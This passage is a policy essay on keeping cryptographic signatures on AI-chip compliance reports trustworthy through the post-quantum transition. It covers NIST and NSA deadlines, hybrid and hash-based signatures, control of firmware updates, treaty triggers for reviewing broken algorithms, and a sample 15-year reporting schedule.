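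PQC Countdown's *NIST's Roadmap* reproduces the table from NIST's draft, which deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve keys with 112 bits of security after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. Stronger keys are disallowed after 2035 without being deprecated first. Encryption Consulting explains that people may still use a deprecated algorithm, with restrictions, while a disallowed one is not approved.

This table ranks 2,048-bit RSA, at 112 bits, below the elliptic curve P-256, at 128, but Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys from March 2027 while still trusting those with 2,048-bit RSA keys. If there is a new attack on 256-bit curves that makes P-256 the weaker algorithm, the draft would have kept it fully approved for five years longer than 2,048-bit RSA. NIST's promised new timetable could replace both dates.

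The 2035 target goes back to a 2022 White House memorandum, written when the quantum threat seemed distant. Google announced its 2029 target on 25 March 2026, and two of its security staff said they hoped an "ambitious timeline" would encourage others (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) attribute the date to progress towards code-breaking quantum computers. Cloudflare connects it to that spring's much lower estimates of how large such a computer must be.

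The June 2026 White House order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* set the 2030 and 2031 dates, citing quantum computers and adversaries who record data now to decrypt later. It also calls for a rule requiring covered government contractors, which could include some AI companies, to comply with the post-quantum standards by the end of 2030. The other federal systems have until 2035. The White House memo implementing the order gives agencies until 2027 to list their cryptography and plan the work, and until 2028 for trials. The memo also requires agencies to move device attestation to post-quantum algorithms.

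The NSA had set its January 2027 date well before the AI companies' disclosures. In December it told owners to hurry but did not change the rule. The disclosures led Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to finish several years from now, to speed up their plans. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) brought its deadline forward from 2029, citing research accelerated by AI. It aims to be ready to issue a new kind of website certificate by the end of March. In the weights example, cutting the replacement time from three years to six months lowers the risk from 13% to 7%.

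Google and the US government disagree about what to replace first. The executive order puts key exchange a year ahead of signatures, while Cloudflare reports that Google gives priority to authentication, which depends on signatures. In Mosca's inequality, recorded secrets have a large *x*, so they are at risk even if the break is far away. A signature that is checked immediately has an *x* of zero and is at risk only if the break comes before replacement is complete. Putting signatures first therefore makes sense if the break may be close, and Cloudflare infers that Google is worried it could come as early as 2030. *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google's cloud business is also working on recorded traffic, with a 2027 deadline and wider goals through 2028.

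Companies that control their own software have a fair chance of meeting these dates for key exchange, given how quickly browsers changed. Signatures will probably take longer, judging by past changes. NIST had to give agencies three extra years to stop signing with SHA-1, and browser makers had to make an exception for Worldpay's terminals. Anthropic and OpenAI can replace the software in their data centres by mid-2027, but they cannot change the keys that manufacturers have fused into the chips.

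## How to plan for the expiry of the cryptography

Past replacements were slow largely because nobody had designed the equipment, or written the rules, with a replacement in mind. Systems that are easy to change in this way have cryptographic agility. *NIST finalizes Cybersecurity Whitepaper 39*, by PQShield, a company that sells post-quantum products, describes agility as the ability to replace or adapt cryptography without disrupting a system's operations or security. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's protocols, adopted guidelines with a similar aim in 2015, and NIST published the final version of its white paper on agility in December 2025.

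The term "cryptographic agility" covers at least three abilities, as Rameshan and Messmer (2026) explain in *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility*. The first lets two machines agree on a new algorithm when they connect, the second lets engineers swap an algorithm in a running system without stopping it, and the third lets a manager order a change without programmers rewriting anything. Many systems have only one of these abilities.

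Rameshan and Messmer compared six common cryptographic programming interfaces, including the usual one for hardware security modules and Amazon's key service. None lets an owner change the algorithm of an existing key, so the owner has to create new keys and re-process everything the old ones protected. None can apply a rule about which algorithms to use, so somebody would have to enforce a treaty's list of algorithms program by program.

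Agility is also hard to write into law. An EU roadmap expects organisations to achieve it by the end of 2030, but experts have not agreed on a definition, according to *Practical Evaluation of the Crypto-Agility Maturity Model* (Wolf, Umezulike and colleagues, 2025). The best-known scoring system requires, for example, an "in-depth understanding" of the system under assessment, which two assessors could easily judge differently. *Maturity²* (Wolf, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) examined three more scoring systems that NIST cites and found that none fully solves this problem.

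A treaty can require a yearly drill to test whether chip owners can switch algorithms in time. Inspectors could pick 500 chips at random and give the owner 30 days to move them to another approved algorithm. An owner who could not do this would find out before the current algorithm is broken.

### The options and their costs

| Option | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable algorithms | Breaks that become public while the update channel is still secure | Spare memory and computing power; somebody has to control the updates |
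| Hybrid of two mathematical families | A break of either one, even a secret break | Longer signatures and more code to check |
| Hash-based signatures for firmware | Breaks of RSA, elliptic curves and lattices | Longer signatures; careful records for some schemes |
| Larger security margin | Attacks that improve gradually | Somewhat longer keys and signatures |
| Renewed time stamps | Later breaks, for records that already exist | An archive has to act before each break |
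| Fixed key lifetimes | Stolen keys, and attacks that take months for each key | Issuing new keys; impossible for keys in fuses |
| Inspection | Any failure of the mathematics | Staff, access and diplomatic friction |

A larger margin is usually the easiest of these to adopt. CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. This is especially good advice for the lattice standards, because their higher levels add components, which makes Anthropic's attack require more computation. If a signature scheme rated at 256 bits lost half its strength, as HAWK did, it would still have 128 bits. But no margin would have protected SIKE, whose largest version was also rated at 256 bits and was broken in 11 seconds.

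Fixed key lifetimes help when an attack is possible but slow. At the slow end of the speculative estimates for P-256, an attacker with a million machines would need 15 months to break each key. A chip that changed its key every year would stop using each one before this attacker could break it. This protection disappears if the attack improves to a few days, or if attackers learn to share work across many keys, as Google DeepMind's researchers proposed for 1,024-bit RSA. An attacker who broke an old key could also forge old reports signed with it, so reports would need time stamps.

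An internet standard from 2007 sets out two ways for an archive to renew time stamps. If only the signature on the old stamp is weakening, the archive gets a new stamp on the old one. This takes almost no work, because one stamp can cover a tree of hashes for millions of records. If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to read every record again and hash it with a stronger function. The three petabytes of training snapshots in the earlier example would take about three and a half days to read at ten gigabytes a second. Renewing every two years on a fixed schedule avoids having to guess when the old algorithm will fail.

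### Negotiation and the weakest option

Some designers distrust agility because an attacker can exploit the choice it offers. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker on the network could push many browsers and websites into using 512-bit RSA keys. Both sides still supported these keys because of the US export rules of the 1990s, although hardly anyone chose them.

WireGuard, a popular program for encrypted network connections, omits negotiation for this reason. Every copy uses the same fixed algorithms, so an attacker has no weaker option to push users towards. But WireGuard's key exchange uses Curve25519, one of the curves that Valsorda suspects. If he is right, every user will need a new version, and old and new copies will not connect to each other without some extra arrangement.

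A treaty could use numbered versions, each with one fixed set of algorithms and a last date. The machines would not need to negotiate algorithms, and the parties could still move from one version to the next. This works only if inspectors refuse the old version after its last date. Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only when nobody trusts any vulnerable key. If an inspector makes an exception for a few old chips, a forger can imitate one of them.

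### Hybrids and hash-based signatures

A hybrid, which signs each report with two schemes, is the only cryptographic option that protects live reports against a break that nobody has announced. The inspector must require both signatures, or a forger could leave out the one that is still secure.

The NSA used to advise against hybrids, but in December it told system owners who need a hybrid key exchange to follow an internet standard. Valsorda thinks it did this because it was in a hurry, since the hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM is the most widely available post-quantum option. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), NIST's final transition report also confirms that products with hybrid key exchange can get government validation.

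Bernstein has long argued for keeping a second layer. In June 2026, on the cr.yp.to blog, he asked what could justify throwing away a "low-cost mitigation" that was already in wide use. He also quoted a statement from the official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice". Five months later Anthropic published an attack that does use this structure, although it is far too slow to be practical.

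The most common hybrid now has a weakness, because an attacker who can break 256-bit curves has only ML-KEM left to defeat. CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and wants NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key cryptography even if they are less efficient. Inefficiency hardly matters for moving model weights. Classic McEliece, which descends from a 1978 system based on error-correcting codes, has public keys of up to about 1.4 megabytes, which is inconvenient for a website but tiny compared with a terabyte of weights.

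A hash-based signature scheme is the natural one to pair with a lattice scheme. Bouke calls it a conservative fallback because cryptographers understand its assumptions best. The smallest signature in SLH-DSA, NIST's general-purpose hash-based standard, takes 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra size would matter little for firmware that changes a few times a year.

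LMS signatures are shorter, but NIST forbids copying an LMS private key out of the hardware module that created it, to stop manufacturers reusing secrets. This rules out an ordinary backup, so a manufacturer has to divide its signing capacity among several modules at the start. Otherwise one broken module could leave it unable to update any chip it has sold.

### Who controls the updates

Whoever can replace a chip's signature algorithm can usually change the rest of its firmware too, including the limits it enforces and the data it reports. Chinese regulators already suspected in 2025 that somebody abroad could disable Nvidia's H20 chip, and an update channel for treaty purposes would give them a stronger reason for that suspicion.

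The chip could require signatures from both governments before it accepts new firmware. This would prevent either government from changing the rules alone, but it would also let either one block a repair. A better arrangement would let either government suspend an algorithm alone but require both to approve a new one. A government might suspend algorithms to stop the reports, so any suspension that leaves the chips without a working signature algorithm should automatically trigger on-site inspections.

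Manufacturers can also make updates less powerful by including a second approved algorithm in a chip's firmware before sale. Switching to it then takes a short signed order and no new code. If the second algorithm also fails, the chip needs new firmware, and both governments would want to examine the code and compare its fingerprint with the one the chips report.

### Rival algorithms

Governments may not trust each other's algorithms. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, lists a Chinese programme for next-generation commercial algorithms that began in February 2025. Even allies coordinate only loosely. In January, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) published a joint roadmap for banks that sets no requirements.

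Requiring two signatures on every report, one in each side's preferred scheme, would address both sides' main fear, which is forgery. Suppose the data centre is in country A and the inspector comes from country B. B fears that A will forge proof of compliance, and A fears that B will forge proof of a violation. If a report counts only with both signatures, A would have to break B's scheme to forge a report, and B would have to break A's, so each side has to trust only the scheme it chose.

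A rival's scheme can also leak information. Many signature schemes mix a random number into each signature, and a dishonest device can choose that number to carry a hidden message. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, studied this problem in the late 1970s, when American planners were considering sealed sensors that would report whether a missile silo was occupied. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify one silo in a thousand. A chip could leak facts about a data centre's work in the same way. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA both have a version that adds no fresh randomness and so always produces the same signature for the same report. The owner can therefore have a chip sign a report twice and check that the signatures match.

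### Expiry dates and triggers

A law that names an algorithm should also set the last date on which it may be used. The EU's tachograph rules set no such date, and manufacturers went on fitting 1,024-bit RSA until 2019. NIST sets one date after which buyers should stop choosing an algorithm and a later one after which owners should stop using it. Its final report, according to Ivezic, deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, whereas the draft did so only for the weaker keys. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives the second date.

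Treaties are slow to amend, so the algorithms belong in a technical annex with a faster procedure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council has 90 days to recommend a change to an annex, and the change passes if no member state objects within another 90 days. It normally takes effect 180 days after approval, so the whole process lasts about a year. That is fast enough for a planned expiry but too slow if an algorithm is suddenly broken, so the parties need to agree in advance on powers to deal with a break.

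New attacks may appear before the expiry date, so the text also needs triggers for an early review. One simple trigger is a published attack that cuts the security of a listed algorithm by at least ten bits. The table applies this trigger to past cases.

| Attack | Loss of security | Does the trigger work? | Warning before a practical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, 1994 | About 12 bits | Yes | 3 years |
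| MD5, 2004 | Complete | Too late | None |
| SHA-1, 2005 | 11 bits | Yes | 12 years |
| AES-128, 2011 | 2 bits | Rightly stays silent | No practical attack so far |
| SIKE, 2022 | Complete | Too late | None |
| Lattice standards, November 2026 | None at the sizes in use | Rightly stays silent | No practical attack so far |

A second trigger, a collision in a hash function's main component, would have given MD5's users eight years' warning, because Dobbertin found such a collision in MD5 in 1996. No trigger of this kind would have helped SIKE's users, because only a hybrid protects against a failure that sudden.

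### Who decides that something is broken

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a possible model for a body of judges. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported its launch on 29 November, when no public evidence had confirmed a practical break. Its members took two weeks to assess Anthropic's lattice results and advise users, which is a reasonable deadline for a similar body.

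Other features of CIRG would need to change for a treaty. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity, none lists a Chinese or Russian institution, and nobody has to follow the group's advice. Under a treaty, the two sides could each appoint some of the judges and choose the rest together. The judges should answer a narrow question, such as whether an attack reduces a listed algorithm's security by ten bits. In a treaty with more members, many governments would depend heavily on the judges, since Bouke classes 25 of 57 countries as dependent on others for their cryptography.

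The judges would also have to deal with false alarms. In 2024 a researcher claimed to have found a fast quantum attack on lattice problems, then withdrew the claim within days because of a mistake (Grover, Haile and colleagues, 2026). Other claims take longer to settle. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, posted a draft with a related claim. Three other researchers published a theorem that they believe rules out his approach, and by mid-October neither side had withdrawn its work.

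When someone makes a serious claim that the cryptography has been broken, the parties should begin with easy steps. They can renew time stamps early and exchange extra fingerprints on paper that same day, then wait for the judges' verdict before replacing anything.

Notice periods should be based on how long owners take to switch algorithms in drills. If owners have shown that they can switch in 30 days, 90 days' notice after a verdict against an algorithm is generous. If they have to replace hardware, they need several years' notice, and inspections have to substitute for the cryptography until the replacement is finished.

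### Old evidence after a break

The agreement should settle the status of old reports before anyone has an interest in the answer. If a signature scheme is broken, the judges would set a cut-off some years before the break was announced, in case someone had known of the attack in secret. A report that both governments can show existed before the cut-off would remain valid. A later report would count only if it also had another signature that nobody had broken. Any other report would be treated as missing, which would lead to an inspection. A government that had broken the rules would then gain little by claiming that an embarrassing report was a forgery.

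### Breaks that only some people know about

In *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, Preneel (2026) asks whether a rival with a code-breaking quantum computer would disclose it. A treaty could require its members to report any cryptography they break, but nobody could enforce this against a government that kept a break secret.

The events of December 2026 raise the same difficulty with a mathematical attack. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the two companies restricted access to their findings and consulted US officials "on what to disclose and when". This secrecy protects the public while owners replace the affected systems. But if the United States and a rival had a treaty on chip reports, one side might now know which signatures could be forged, while the other would have to guess.

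Governments' treatment of their own systems is easier to observe, so a treaty could require a review whenever a member government tells its agencies to stop using a listed algorithm or to avoid new spending on it. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recounts that the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, and ten years later advised those who had not done so to save their money for quantum-resistant algorithms. This rule would have triggered a review of elliptic curves in 2015. The NSA's advice is cautious because some of its secrets must be kept for 75 years or more, so the parties would sometimes replace an algorithm earlier than they needed to.

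Companies could also record the attacks they discover without revealing them. A company that found an attack could write it down, hash the file and lodge the hash with the judges the same day. When the company published the attack years later, the judges could use the hash to check how long it had known and set the cut-off for old evidence accordingly. This would not reveal whether a third party had found the attack sooner.

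### A 15-year agreement on chip reports

Suppose two governments agree that 100,000 AI chips will each send a signed report every day from January 2028 to December 2042. Each report carries an ML-DSA signature, at the highest security level, and an SLH-DSA signature. The chips accept firmware only if both governments have signed it with LMS. Older chips have fused elliptic-curve keys that cannot be changed, so inspectors must record new keys for them by hand before they can join.

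| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | Version 1 starts, and both governments file a fingerprint of the list of chip keys on paper |
| Every month | They exchange a paper fingerprint covering all the month's reports |
| Every year | Inspectors run the 30-day replacement drill on 500 chips |
| Every two years | Both archives renew their time stamps |
| December 2031 | Deadline for choosing version 2 |
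| January 2033 | Version 2 starts |
| December 2033 | Version 1 expires |
| December 2036 | Deadline for choosing version 3 |
| January 2038 | Version 3 starts |
| December 2038 | Version 2 expires |
| December 2042 | Reporting ends, but the archives go on renewing time stamps for ten years |

If version 1's algorithms are still sound, the parties may agree to use them in version 2 with new keys. If they cannot agree by the deadline, version 1 still expires and inspections replace the reports, which gives a government that dislikes inspectors a reason to compromise.

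Fifteen years of reports from all the chips fit on one large hard disk. If a report is ten kilobytes long, the two signatures bring it to about 22 kilobytes, and the reports take up 12 terabytes in total.

Using two signatures matters more than the schedule. At the historical rate of 2.9% a year, a single signature algorithm has a 35% chance of failing within 15 years. At three times that rate, which is a cautious assumption for public-key cryptography now, the chance is 73%. Forging a hash-based signature requires something close to a second-preimage attack, and the historical rate for those attacks implies about a 4% chance of failure over the same period. If the two schemes fail independently, the chance that both fail is about 3%. If the parties also notice each failure and replace the broken scheme within a year, the chance that both are broken at once drops to roughly 0.5%. But a well-resourced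 cheat could keep a break secret, so the parties wouldn't know to replace the scheme, and 3% is the better estimate of that risk.

Suppose that on 1 March 2035 researchers publish an attack that cuts the security of ML-DSA to 90 bits. The attacker with a million machines would still need about 40 years to forge a signature, so this is not an emergency. One government suspends ML-DSA that afternoon, and the chips then sign their reports with SLH-DSA alone. The judges confirm the attack on 15 March and set the cut-off for old evidence at March 2030. The ML-DSA signatures on reports from the five years since then no longer count as evidence, but the SLH-DSA signatures on those reports still do. By June, both governments have signed a firmware update that adds a replacement for ML-DSA.

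If SLH-DSA also fails before the update is ready, inspectors have to visit, but they do not need to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips are missing or altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At five minutes per chip, checking the sample takes one inspector about three working days. Such a visit shows that the chips are there and intact, but it reveals little about what they have been computing. To check that, inspectors need training snapshots and a place to replay them that both sides trust. The parties should run a visit like this every year from the start, partly because arguments over access are easier to settle when nobody is under suspicion. The visits would also catch stolen hardware keys, which, judging by past experience, will be a more common problem than broken algorithms.
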